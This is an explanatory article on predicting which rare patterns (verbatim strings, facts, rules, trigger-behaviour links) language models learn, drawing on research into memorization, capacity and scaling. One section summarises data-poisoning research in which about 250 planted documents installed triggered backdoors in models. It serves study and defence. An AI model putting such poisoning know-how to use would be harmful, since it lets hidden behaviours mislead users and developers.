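# Predicting Which Rare Training Patterns a Capacity-Limited Model Will Learn

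## What does it mean for a model to learn a rare pattern?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developers train it on a very large collection of documents, and most of what it can do depends on patterns that occur thousands or millions of times in those documents, such as grammar, well-known facts, and the usual structure of a recipe or contract. A rare pattern is a string, fact, rule, or link between a cue and a behavior that appears in a very small share of the training data, perhaps a few dozen times or only once. The model learns some rare patterns, while others leave no measurable trace. Whether it learns a rare pattern matters most when the pattern is a patient's name, a password, or an example that an attacker planted.

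### What training does with a document

The model is a neural network, a long series of additions and multiplications whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Its input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how bad this prediction was, and it rises as the probability assigned to the actual next token falls. On the usual logarithmic scale, the loss is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred.

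Training starts from random parameter values (the initialization) and repeats one cycle. The system takes a batch, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines as the set of examples used in one training iteration, and computes the average loss on it. It then computes the gradient, which shows which direction of change in each parameter would lower that loss, and moves each parameter slightly in that direction. This step is called a gradient update. The cycle doesn't store documents, so a document affects the model only through its contribution to these averaged updates.

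For a rare pattern, that contribution is small and seldom repeated. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, trained on 33 trillion tokens in batches of up to 94.4 million tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model in *Olmo 3* (2025) was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in its main stage, in roughly 1.4 million batches of about 4.2 million tokens each. If 250 documents scattered at random through a corpus of that size carry some pattern, about one batch in 5,700 contains it.

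Even in that batch the pattern has little weight. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents averaging 1,680 tokens. A document of that length would make up 0.04% of an Olmo batch. The rest of the batch, and the thousands of batches before the next exposure (the next time the model is trained on an instance of the pattern), move the parameters for unrelated reasons, so it is perhaps more surprising that any such pattern survives than that many do not.

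### Four kinds of rare pattern

"The model learned it" can mean quite different things, and each calls for its own test.

A *verbatim string* is an exact sequence of tokens, such as a software license key or a paragraph from one court filing. Researchers test whether a model has learned one by prompting it with the opening and comparing its output with the original continuation. *Memorization*, the storing of particular training examples, usually refers to this case. Some definitions require the string to be rare. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) lists "k-eidetic" memorization, in which a model can reproduce a string that appears in at most k training examples.

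A model can learn an *isolated fact* without memorizing the text that states it. If two local newspapers report that a village bridge opened in 1931, the model may correctly answer "When did the bridge open?" even if it can't recite either article. We can therefore test whether a model knows a fact by asking a question, but it's hard to be sure that the answer came from the rare documents, since a real fact may appear elsewhere or be easy to guess. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with generated documents about invented events, in styles ranging from news articles to blog posts. Its multiple-choice tests include only questions that a strong model could not answer without being shown the documents. The experiments also suggest that the conditions that favor reciting a text may differ from those that favor learning its facts, so a result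 about memorizing strings may not apply to facts.

A *rule* covers cases that training never included. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) mixed two artificial rules into ordinary training text. For one, they gave 100 arbitrary tokens a hidden order. Each example showed two of these tokens and a label for how they compared. They trained on half of the 10,000 possible pairs and held back the rest. The other rule was modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. The test for a rule is accuracy on the held-out half, because a model that had only memorized its 5,000 training pairs would do well on those and guess on the others.

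The last kind is a *link between a trigger and a behavior*. Someone can create such a link through data poisoning, which means planting examples in the training data to give the model a behavior its developer does not want. Researchers call the behavior a backdoor if it appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. In one of Souly and colleagues' experiments, the planted behavior was switching from English to German. Researchers usually measure the attack success rate, the share of test prompts containing the trigger on which the planted behavior appears. If the model switches to German on 270 of 300 such prompts, the rate is 90%.

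A model that always wrote German would score 100% on that measure, so Souly and colleagues also counted how often the model stayed in English, both when the trigger was absent and when the prompt contained a similar-looking phrase. A backdoor resembles both a string and a rule, because the trigger is a fixed sequence but the behavior has to carry over to prompts that were never in the training data. It is also easy to miss, since an ordinary evaluation would not normally include the trigger. Backdoor examples can be very rare in the training data. In a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents amounting to 0.00016% of the training tokens were enough to install a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish.

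### Scoring a verbatim string

Strings have the most developed measure. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, prompted models with the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and let them generate the next 32, taking the most probable token at each step. The memorization score is the share of continuation tokens that the model reproduces exactly, position by position:

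score = (positions where the generated token equals the original token) / (number of tokens in the continuation)

A score of 1 means that the model reproduced the whole continuation, and they counted a sequence as memorized only if it had that score. One of their illustrations uses a continuation shortened to ten tokens, including the full stop. The prompt is "The patient name is" and the true continuation is "Jane Doe and she lives in the United States." The model writes "John Doe and he lives in the United Kingdom." Seven of the ten tokens match, so the score is 0.7.

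The score in the example overstates how much private information the model reproduced, because the three misses are the first name, the pronoun and the country, which are most of what was private in the sentence. The score can also understate how much text the model reproduced. If the model inserts one extra word near the start, every later token shifts by one place and stops matching, even when the rest of the text is right. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) also mentions this limit, that the score counts only exact token matches.

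A model can also get a perfect score on text it has not memorized, because some text is predictable. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by comparing 5,000 Wikipedia passages from a model's training data with 5,000 similar passages dated after the training data ended. They gave the model, OLMo 2 32B, 50 tokens of each passage as a prompt. With endings of 10 tokens, it correctly completed about 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the later ones, which it should not have seen in training. Ordinary prediction could therefore account for roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization. With endings of 50 tokens, the rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%, and the second figure came from one passage whose text had reached the training data. Biderman and colleagues used 32-token continuations, so predictable text may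 explain some of their perfect scores, though probably a much smaller share than at 10 tokens.

Failing to produce a string is only weak evidence that a model has not learned it. Cooper and colleagues also computed the exact probability that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B would correctly continue passages of *The Da Vinci Code*, and did the same for a later book by the same author that the model had not seen. After they removed quotations of older material from the later book, passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* had a higher probability than anything in the later book. Yet only 12.3% of the novel would be likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. A developer who samples a few outputs and sees nothing alarming therefore learns more about what users will encounter than about what the parameters contain.

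### Why a pattern may be missing

If a model fails all of these tests for a pattern, there are at least three possible explanations, and the finished model can look the same under all of them.

The model may be unable to represent the pattern, meaning that no setting of its parameters would give the right outputs. This is a limit of capacity, the amount a model can store or represent. One way to check for this is to train the same kind of model on the pattern alone. Huang and colleagues chose artificial tasks for their small-scale experiments that every model could learn in isolation, so inability to represent a task could not explain why a model failed on it in a mixture.

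Or the model may not have seen enough of the pattern. In that case more training on the same mixture will eventually help. A standard formula for how loss depends on scale makes the distinction fairly concrete:

L = L₀ + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. As D grows without limit, the last term goes to zero, but A / N^α doesn't change. Huang and colleagues use this to divide a large model's advantage over a small one into a part that the small model could recover with more data and a part that it could never recover. They acknowledge that the argument is only suggestive, since the formula may not hold in the limit. The formula also describes only the average loss over the whole corpus, not which patterns account for the loss that remains.

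The third possibility is that the model could represent the pattern and has seen it a fair number of times, but training does not keep it. Each exposure moves the parameters toward the pattern. Updates from other data then move them back, which is called interference. If little survives until the next exposure, the model starts again from almost nothing. The amount that survives is the pattern's retention. Huang and colleagues describe the result in small models as an "update-and-forget loop". A sign of this loop is that the spacing of exposures affects learning. In their language-model runs, the same total number of instances led to a higher loss on the task when they arrived in widely separated clumps.

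These explanations can all be true at once, and Huang and colleagues treat them as complementary. But they have different implications for changes to the training plan. If the model cannot represent a pattern, it will not learn it however long it trains. If it has seen the pattern too few times, longer training may help. If it fails to retain the pattern, a larger model or a different data order could solve the problem without any new examples.

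### The developer's question

A developer may have a corpus that contains a few dangerous examples, such as leaked medical records or documents that an attacker may have planted. The developer would like to know, before paying for the training run, which of them will affect the model. Biderman and colleagues described a similar problem in 2023, in which an engineer wants to keep a model from memorizing a small undesirable part of its data. They use the rule of thumb that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, that is about 2.5 × 10²³ operations. Checking after training also takes a lot of compute, since running the whole corpus through the finished model once would take about a third as much as training it.

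A forecast that takes less compute can be graded by its precision and recall. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sensitive passages and the finished model has memorized 40 of them. The forecast listed 25 passages, and 20 of those were among the 40. Precision is the share of predicted cases that occur, here 20 out of 25, or 80%. Recall is the share of occurring cases that were predicted, here 20 out of 40, or 50%. Plain accuracy would be misleading, because the forecast was right about 975 of the 1,000 passages, but a forecast that listed none would have been right about 960.

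For this developer, a miss is much worse than a false alarm. A false alarm leads the developer to abandon a cheap trial run or remove a harmless passage, whereas a miss leads them to pay for a full model that can leak the passage. Biderman and colleagues therefore care mainly about recall and would accept low precision to get it, but their own early forecasts, on a family of models called Pythia, had high precision but low recall.

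Developers already forecast a model's average loss before training. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call such prediction routine but say that predicting which specific sequences a model will memorize is still an open problem. Forecasting average loss helps little with that problem because a rare pattern barely affects the average. If a pattern makes up 0.00016% of the training tokens, and learning it perfectly lowers the loss on those tokens by 10, the average loss over the corpus falls by roughly 0.000016, which is too small to see on a loss curve.

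## How much can a model store, and which rare patterns are worth storing?

Neural networks store many examples that they have seen only once, and image classifiers can learn even labels that researchers assigned at random. Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a model may need to store such examples to be accurate on new data, even though its capacity is limited and any one example may never be relevant again.

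### The case for keeping one-off examples

Feldman's argument starts with how real data is distributed. A category such as "bird" consists of many narrow subpopulations, for example one species photographed from below in poor light. A few are common and a great many are rare, but the rare ones together account for a large share of all cases. Such a distribution has a "long tail".

A training set of n examples will therefore contain many subpopulations exactly once. If the model can't infer the correct label for such an example from the rest of the data, it can get the example right only by memorizing the label. If the subpopulation makes up about one in n of all cases, it may well come up again in new data, and memorizing the one example improves accuracy on the whole subpopulation. If it is a far rarer outlier, memorizing it has almost no benefit. But a single example doesn't reveal how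 common its subpopulation is, so a model has to memorize the useless examples as well to get the benefit of the useful ones.

A hypothetical example shows how memorizing every one-off example can improve accuracy even when most of them are practically useless. Suppose that 100,000 moderately rare subpopulations each make up one in a million cases, and 10 million outliers each make up one in 100 million. A training set of one million examples will contain about 37,000 of the moderately rare subpopulations exactly once, and about 99,000 of the outliers exactly once. If the model memorizes all 136,000, and would otherwise have been wrong about them, its accuracy on new cases rises by about 3.8 percentage points. The outliers contribute only 0.1 of those points, although they make up nearly three quarters of the memorized examples.

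Feldman proved a general lower bound on the cost of not memorizing:

excess error ≥ τ₁ × (expected number of one-off examples that the model gets wrong)

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

Excess error is the error above the lowest achievable level, α is the frequency of a subpopulation, and E is an average over the possible frequencies. τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appears exactly once in n examples. Feldman calculated τ₁ for 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations that follow Zipf's law, under which the kth most common subpopulation is 1/k as frequent as the most common. There, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the training examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. A learner that fails to fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible.

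This theorem concerns the best strategy for accuracy, not how training works. A gradient update lowers the loss on the current batch whether or not learning that batch will be useful later. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) suggests that the theorem and training practice are connected because developers have tuned their training methods for accuracy on long-tailed data, which favors methods that memorize readily.

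They also tested the theory on image classifiers. Their memorization score for an example is the probability that a model labels it correctly after training on it, minus the probability that a model labels it correctly after training without it. To estimate these scores, they trained thousands of models on random 70% subsets of the data and compared the models trained with each example to those trained without it, because retraining without each example in turn would have taken millions of runs.

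On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, about 32% of the training examples scored at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, against 2.6 for a random set of the same size. That difference is modest, but the theory also predicts, more specifically, that each memorized example should help with a few closely matching test cases. Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 such pairs of training and test images, involving 1,462 different test images. For 1,298 of those test images, only one training image had a large effect. On CIFAR-100, a set of smaller images, removing the influential training examples lowered accuracy by 2.54 points, and the matching test images accounted for 2.38 of those points.

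This is good evidence for the theory in image classification, although the pairs with the strongest influence were mostly near-duplicates or photos from the same series. The evidence for language is thinner. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory systematically on language tasks. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) treats that test as support, but says it is unclear how far the theoretical settings carry over to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorized rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of features.

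### Capacity in bits per parameter

Feldman's theorem does not account for the capacity a model uses to store a pattern. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much language models can store by training them on biographies of invented people. They drew each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random, so a model could not infer them from any rule. They measured storage in bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Each person's details, excluding the name, contained about 47.6 bits. The models used a slightly modified version of the GPT-2 design and had between 1 million and 500 million parameters.

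Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the information in the names and attributes, not the ordinary English around them. For the attributes, the count is:

stored bits = N × (log₂ S − remaining loss in bits)

N is the number of people, S is the number of possible combinations of attributes, and the remaining loss is the model's average uncertainty about a person's attributes. If the model recalls everyone perfectly, the remaining loss is zero and each person contributes the full 47.6 bits. Adding a similar count for names and dividing by the number of parameters gives the capacity ratio.

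With 1,000 exposures to each fact, the ratio peaked at slightly over 2 bits per parameter, and no model exceeded 2.3. With 100 exposures, it peaked at about 1 bit. Capacity measured this way therefore depends on training as well as size, and a model can store less information about rare facts than about common ones.

How much a model can store also depends on the rest of its training data. In one experiment, seven eighths of the training tokens came from biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared less than once on average. The model still saw each useful biography 100 times, but its capacity for these biographies fell by a factor of 20. It learned almost nothing about the extra people, so they can't simply have filled up the available space. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special marker at the start of every useful biography, capacity fell only by a factor of 2. When the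 extra data repeated the same 1,000 people, capacity didn't fall.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) isolated memorization by training small GPT-style models on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. To measure how much a model had memorized, they took the total information in the dataset and subtracted the bits needed to encode the dataset using the model's predictions.

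As the dataset grew, the amount memorized rose and then leveled off. The plateau averaged 3.51 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit precision, so doubling the precision added little. The largest model in this comparison had 6.86 million parameters and stored about 25 million bits at 16-bit precision, equivalent to some 36,000 sequences.

Ordinary text also contains patterns that a model can reuse, so Morris and colleagues measured memorization by subtracting what a reference model that had learned general patterns well could predict. On web text, the memorization that remained rose with dataset size until the model reached capacity, then fell as the model got better at predicting new text. One explanation they give is that a model that can no longer store every passage separately has to share information between passages. On the largest datasets, with duplicates removed,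 models completed training passages about as often as unseen ones.

### Why the estimates differ

The figures of 2 and 3.6 bits probably do not conflict, because the experiments measured different things. A model trained on biographies also uses capacity to learn English sentences and how to look up the right attribute for each name, and this capacity is left out of the measurement. A model trained on random strings has nothing to learn except the strings, so everything it stores is counted. Neither paper tested this explanation directly.

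The number of exposures may also matter. Morris and colleagues trained their models on 2,048 sequences per step for a million steps, so each sequence appeared about 128,000 times in a set of 16,000 but only about 256 times in a set of 8 million. One model stored only a little over half as much with the larger set. However, Allen-Zhu and Li doubted that more than 1,000 exposures would raise their ratio further. The varied wording of their biographies is also an unlikely cause, since capacity was slightly lower when each person had a single fixed text. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a practical range of 2 to 4 bits.

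At 2 bits per parameter, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model could hold 14 billion bits, or roughly 0.002 bits for each token in its main training stage, so it can store only a tiny part of its training data. But a random 16-character password contains only about 105 bits, which would take up the capacity of about 50 parameters. The model therefore almost always has room for one more rare pattern, but the pattern is worth storing only if it lowers the loss more than using that room for something else.

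### Packing the knapsack

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied this competition by mixing synthetic biographies into web text. They trained Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and varied the mixing ratio r, the share of the training data made up of biographies. To test whether a model had learned a fact, they gave it the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checked whether it produced the exact answer.

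Their main finding was that learning began abruptly. They trained 70-million-parameter models on 32 billion tokens, including biographies of 320,000 people, and repeated the training with three random seeds. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.4%.

| Biographies' share of the data | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
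| 45% | 58.1% |

Even at a 30% share, each of the 320,000 people accounts for only about one token in a million. The switch was sharper in models with 410 million parameters trained on biographies of 1.28 million people, where accuracy was near zero at a 30% share and about 80% at 40%. When model size increased at a fixed mixing ratio, accuracy similarly stayed near zero up to a critical size and then quickly rose above 60%. This critical size was larger when biographies made up a smaller share of the training data.

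More training barely helped below the threshold. When Gu and colleagues extended the 70-million-parameter run at a 20% share to 512 billion tokens, each biography appeared about 3,000 times, but accuracy was still near zero. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, which used only biographies, 1,000 exposures were enough to reach full capacity. A simple lack of space can't explain the failure, because the attributes of 320,000 people amount to 15 million bits, at about 47 bits per person, and a model with 70 million parameters could in theory hold 140 million.

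Gu and colleagues explain the result by treating a fully trained model as an ideal learner that reaches the lowest average loss possible with M bits of storage. Choosing what to store is like packing a knapsack with divisible goods, such as flour and rice. The best method is to keep adding whatever has the most value per unit of weight. Here the weight is the number of bits and the value is the reduction in average loss.

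For equally common random facts, every bit has the same value, r × p, where p is how often each fact comes up within the biographies. Web text is different, because the most useful regularities come first and each further bit is worth less. Suppose that the loss on web text is C + A/m^α after the model has devoted m bits to it, where C, A and α are constants. The next bit then lowers the overall loss by:

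(1 − r) × α × A / m^(α+1)

As long as this is more than r × p, the model uses all its capacity for web text and learns none of the facts. Once the two are equal, all additional capacity goes to the facts until the model has learned every one. Any capacity beyond that goes to web text again.

### A switch in numbers

A hypothetical set of biographies covers 200,000 people, with 50 bits of facts and 100 tokens of text for each. The facts total 10 million bits, and learning them all would lower the loss on the biographies by 0.5 bits per token. If the biographies are 1% of the training data, this would lower the average loss by 0.005 bits per token, or 0.0005 for each million bits of storage.

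Suppose also that α is 0.5 and that, after m million bits, another million bits for web text would lower the average loss by 4/m^1.5. (This ignores the small effect of r on the web text's share.) At m = 300 this comes to 0.00077, which is more than the facts offer. At m = 400 it is exactly 0.0005. The best allocation for models of different sizes is then:

| Capacity (million bits) | For web text | For biographies | Share of facts stored |
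|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 0 | 0% |
| 400 | 400 | 0 | 0% |
| 405 | 400 | 5 | 50% |
| 410 | 400 | 10 | 100% |
| 500 | 490 | 10 | 100% |

Increasing capacity by 2.5% takes the model from storing none of the facts to storing all of them. With capacity fixed at 400 million bits, raising the biographies' share of the data from 1% to 1.04% has the same effect. In a model with four times the capacity, the critical share is only 0.125%, one eighth as large, because 4^1.5 is 8.

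The example also suggests that deleting some biographies can help a model learn the rest. If the biographies' share is 0.6%, a model with 400 million bits of capacity learns none of them. If the developer deletes half of the people and shows the others twice as often, each remaining fact becomes twice as valuable per bit, and the model learns all 100,000 remaining biographies.

Gu and colleagues tried this with a 410-million-parameter model, keeping the biographies at 20% of the data. With all 1.28 million people, accuracy was 0.4%. When they kept only half the people, it rose to 37.5%. Keeping 56.25% gave 39.8%, but keeping 62.5% gave only 1.2%. These results are hard to explain without some kind of threshold in how often each fact appears.

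### How the threshold changes with size

In the knapsack account, the critical mixing ratio is proportional to 1/(p × M^(α+1)), and the minimum frequency at which a model learns a single fact is proportional to 1/M^(α+1). To test this, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups, ranging from common to very rare, and mixed them into web text so that the biographies made up 1% of the total. For each model size, they checked the groups from most to least common until they found one with accuracy below 80%.

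The frequency of that group was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152. The exponent predicted from the loss on web text was 1.283. A model ten times as large could therefore learn facts about 14 times rarer, rather than the predicted 19 times. Published models, including the Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, showed a similar trend when the popularity of Wikipedia pages was used as a stand-in for the frequency of facts. The slope varied between families, though, and page views are only a rough guide to what is in the training data.

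The power law is probably the best evidence for the knapsack account, since Gu and colleagues derived the exponent from a separate measurement and came fairly close. But limited capacity may not be the whole cause. The theory describes an ideal learner that has finished training, and real models may be far from that. In the experiments, the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy grew at least exponentially as the biographies' share shrank, which is a result about learning speed. The switch also appeared in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters after only 2 billion and 1 billion tokens of training, respectively, well short of what the theory assumes. Forgetting facts between exposures could produce some of the same behavior.

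### A rule and its exceptions

Gu and colleagues assume that the facts and the web text contain separate information. But many rare patterns are exceptions to a common one. For example, "went" is an exception to the rule for forming the English past tense. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyzes how a single network can learn both a rule and its exceptions.

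In their model, each input is a list of random numbers. Most inputs are labeled +1 or −1 by a rule, which is the sign of a fixed weighted sum of those numbers. The remaining fraction ε have random labels, and these are the facts. The learner isn't told which are which. The two measures of success are how many of the random labels it reproduces and how well it applies the rule to new inputs.

A linear learner, which can compute only a weighted sum of its inputs, can't do well on both the rule and the random labels. If it recovered the rule perfectly, it would get half of the random labels wrong, and if it adjusts its weights to fit those labels, it departs from the rule. Farné and colleagues compared the linear learner with kernel regression, which predicts from how similar a new input is to each training input. The kernels they studied correspond to an extremely wide network in which only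 the last layer learns.

Two numbers describe how such a learner divides its capacity. The first, μ₁, is the strength of its linear part, which captures the rule. The other, μ⋆, is the strength of its nonlinear part, which can change the prediction for one training input with little effect on others. Regularization, a penalty on large weights, also matters. As the penalty approaches zero, any of these learners with a nonlinear part memorizes all the facts, but it may learn the rule less well as a result. When the loss is the squared error, the best balance is:

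μ₁/μ⋆ = 1 / √(π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

This ratio is about 1.03 if 10% of the labels are random and 0.83 if 20% are, so more exceptions require a stronger nonlinear part. At exactly this ratio, the learner memorizes every fact and also applies the rule as well as any learner of this type can. At a higher ratio, it can apply the rule equally well only with a penalty that makes it lose some facts. At a lower ratio, it keeps the facts but applies the rule less well. With the hinge loss, another common loss function, no ratio is quite optimal for both.

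The balance between learning a rule and storing its exceptions need not be fixed in advance. Farné and colleagues also trained networks to tell cats from dogs while memorizing random labels for 1,228 pictures of cars. With fixed random features, the network failed to memorize a substantial fraction of the car labels at the setting that was best for cats and dogs. A four-layer network that learned its own features memorized all of them at its best setting for cats and dogs. This result suggests that a rule and its exceptions compete much less for capacity if the network has learned suitable features, though Farné and colleagues do not claim that depth alone made the difference.

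### Which items does the model keep?

Bits per parameter measures a model's total capacity. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1 million parameters has room for the attributes of about 42,000 of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people. If it trains on 100,000 people who all appear equally often, we can't predict from its capacity which 42,000 it will know. It might instead learn some attributes of everyone, such as their majors but not their birth dates. In Gu and colleagues' 70-million-parameter model, trained on data that was 40% biographies, accuracy was 51% for majors and only 17% for birth dates, although both appeared equally often. A birth date has many more possible values, so it takes more bits to store.

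A frequency threshold helps predict which groups of patterns a model will learn, but not which individual patterns. Gu and colleagues' cutoff was 80% accuracy in a group of 100 equally common people, so a model could be above the threshold and still get up to a fifth of the answers about that group wrong. Two training runs with the same accuracy could also have stored facts about different people. Ranking patterns by how much each one lowers the average loss would not predict which individuals are learned either, because people with the same frequency and the same kinds of facts would be tied.

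## In what order does a model learn common, rare and complex patterns?

Facts of the same kind that are equally common tie in any ranking by usefulness, but most rare patterns differ from the patterns they compete with in both frequency and complexity. Huang and colleagues built a simple network for which they could derive the ranking exactly, then checked whether language models learn patterns in a similar order.

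### A network with room for N features

The network has to solve a mixture of regression tasks, each of which requires computing certain numbers from a list of 1,024 random numbers. All the tasks share one encoder, which compresses the input into N numbers, where N is the network's width. Each task has its own decoder, which computes the answer from those N numbers. Each input is labeled with its task, so the network always uses the right decoder. The encoder and decoders are linear, meaning they only compute weighted sums.

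Each task depends on several features, and no two tasks share a feature. A feature here is a direction in the input that the encoder can either keep or drop. Its strength, λ, is how much it contributes to the variation in the task's answer. A simple task has most of its strength in one or two features, while a complex task has it spread across many.

Suppose that the encoder drops one feature. The decoder can't reconstruct it from the others, because the input numbers are independent, so the squared error on that task rises by λ. But the task makes up only a share π of the training examples. The average loss therefore rises by:

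u = π × λ

Huang and colleagues call u the feature's utility. The total loss is the sum of the dropped features' utilities, so an encoder with room for N features minimizes the loss by keeping the N with the highest utility.

The encoder can't do better by dividing one of its N numbers between two features than by giving it to the more useful one. If it turns the corresponding direction by an angle θ from the first feature toward the second, it captures a share cos²θ of the first and sin²θ of the second, so the loss falls by u₁cos²θ + u₂sin²θ. This is a weighted average of the two utilities, so it can't be greater than the larger one. Ky Fan's maximum principle, a theorem from linear algebra, extends the argument to all N directions at once. The result resembles the knapsack account, except that every feature here takes up the same amount of room.

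### Two tasks in competition

In a small example, task A makes up 95% of the training examples and task B makes up 5%. Both have five features, with strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25. A's utilities are 0.95, 0.238, 0.106, 0.059 and 0.038, while B's strongest feature has a utility of 0.05. As the width increases, the best encoder adds features in this order:

| Width | Feature added | Utility | Share of A captured | Share of B captured |
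|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A's first | 0.950 | 68% | 0% |
| 2 | A's second | 0.238 | 85% | 0% |
| 3 | A's third | 0.106 | 93% | 0% |
| 4 | A's fourth | 0.059 | 97% | 0% |
| 5 | B's first | 0.050 | 97% | 68% |
| 6 | A's fifth | 0.038 | 100% | 68% |
| 7 | B's second | 0.013 | 100% | 85% |

At width 4, the best network learns nearly all of A and none of B, although one feature would get B mostly right. More training at this width can't improve on this, because the table lists the lowest possible loss at each width.

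A small change in the data can have the same effect as an extra unit of width. If B's share rises from 5% to 6%, the utility of its first feature becomes 0.06, just above the 0.059 of A's fourth feature, so a network of width 4 learns B's first feature.

Complexity also counts against B. Suppose B had the same total strength, about 1.46, but divided equally among its five features. Each would have a utility of about 0.015, less than any of A's. The model would need a sixth unit of width to learn any of B, and that unit would capture only 20% of the task.

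### Testing the ranking

Huang and colleagues trained such networks on 32 tasks, usually with the kth most common task's frequency proportional to 1/k², so that the most common task made up about 62% of the examples and the rarest about 0.06%. In the main experiments, each task needed five features to cover 90% of its signal. The loss on each task closely matched what it would be if the network kept only the N features with the highest utility.

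For a sharper test, Huang and colleagues used a simpler version in which every task had a single feature of the same strength. A network of width N should then learn exactly the N most common tasks. They trained networks of 17 widths from 1 to 64 and, for each task, found the smallest width at which the network captured more than half of the task's feature. These widths matched the prediction, apart from small differences due to the gaps between the widths they tried.

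In these experiments, ranking by utility gives much the same order as ranking by frequency, because all the tasks are equally complex. To separate the two, Huang and colleagues made the rarer tasks more complex. In the most extreme case, the number of features needed to cover 90% of a task's signal ranged from 2 for the simplest task to 12 for the most complex. Frequency alone then gave the wrong order. The third feature of the rarest and most complex task had enough utility for the network to learn it before some weaker features of more common tasks. Utility still predicted the losses well.

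These results are strong evidence for the ranking in this kind of network, but the setting is favorable. The experimenters chose every frequency and strength, and a linear encoder tends to reach the best solution during training. The tasks also share no features, so learning one can't help with another, whereas related skills in language probably do help each other.

### Loss that more data cannot remove

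To check whether networks failed to learn rare tasks only because training stopped too early, Huang and colleagues extended some runs from 100,000 steps to 1 million, at six widths from 8 to 256. On tasks whose features fell below the cutoff, the networks still did about as badly as if they had always guessed the average answer.

Huang and colleagues use the standard scaling formula to argue that the same thing should happen in language models. Suppose the formula's term for model size, A/N^α, is 0.40 for a small model and 0.20 for a large one, and its term for data, B/D^β, is 0.05 for both at the current amount of data. The small model's loss is then 0.20 higher. Unlimited data would lower the small model's loss by 0.05, leaving it 0.15 above the large model's current loss. Because the loss is averaged over all the data, the large model must already predict some part of the data better than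 the small model could with any amount of training.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this holds only if the power laws do. If the curve for a small model eventually bent downward, the model might learn some of the missing patterns. Unlike the formula, the toy network also shows which patterns it cannot learn, because its remaining loss is the sum of the utilities of the dropped features. However, this is a result about linear networks.

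### Rare rules in language models

For a more realistic test, Huang and colleagues trained OLMo language models with roughly 4M, 20M, 300M, 1B and 4B parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted examples of their two artificial rules, comparison in a hidden order and modular addition, into the text. The models differed mainly in width, though the smallest also had fewer layers.

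The frequency of the inserted examples ranged from 7.8 × 10⁻³ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ per token. Each batch had about 4.2 million tokens, so at the lowest frequency a three-token comparison example appeared once every ten batches. A full run of 50,000 batches would then contain about 5,000 examples, roughly one for each of the 5,000 training pairs. At 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, one example appeared per batch, so each pair would appear about ten times in a full run.

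Larger models learned rarer rules. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills that small ones miss* describes a grid of model sizes and rule frequencies in which almost all the successes are among the larger models and at the higher frequencies. The smallest model that can learn a rule therefore depends on how often the rule appears. The experiment can locate that minimum size only roughly, because it tested just five sizes, each at least three times as large as the one before.

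The effect of model size changed with the frequency of the pattern. For the comparison rule, Huang and colleagues plotted each model's loss on the rule against its loss on ordinary text. At frequencies between 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.4 × 10⁻⁶, or about 100 to 10 examples per batch, all the sizes followed roughly the same curve, and larger models only moved along it faster. At one example per batch, the smaller models started on the same curve, but their loss on the rule then leveled off, one after another, while the larger models kept improving. The larger models also did better for the same amount of compute, so training a smaller model for longer would not have been an efficient substitute.

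The larger models also had high accuracy on the held-out pairs, so they had learned the rule, not just their training examples. For modular addition, only larger models trained at higher frequencies showed "grokking", in which a model first memorizes its examples and later starts to solve new ones.

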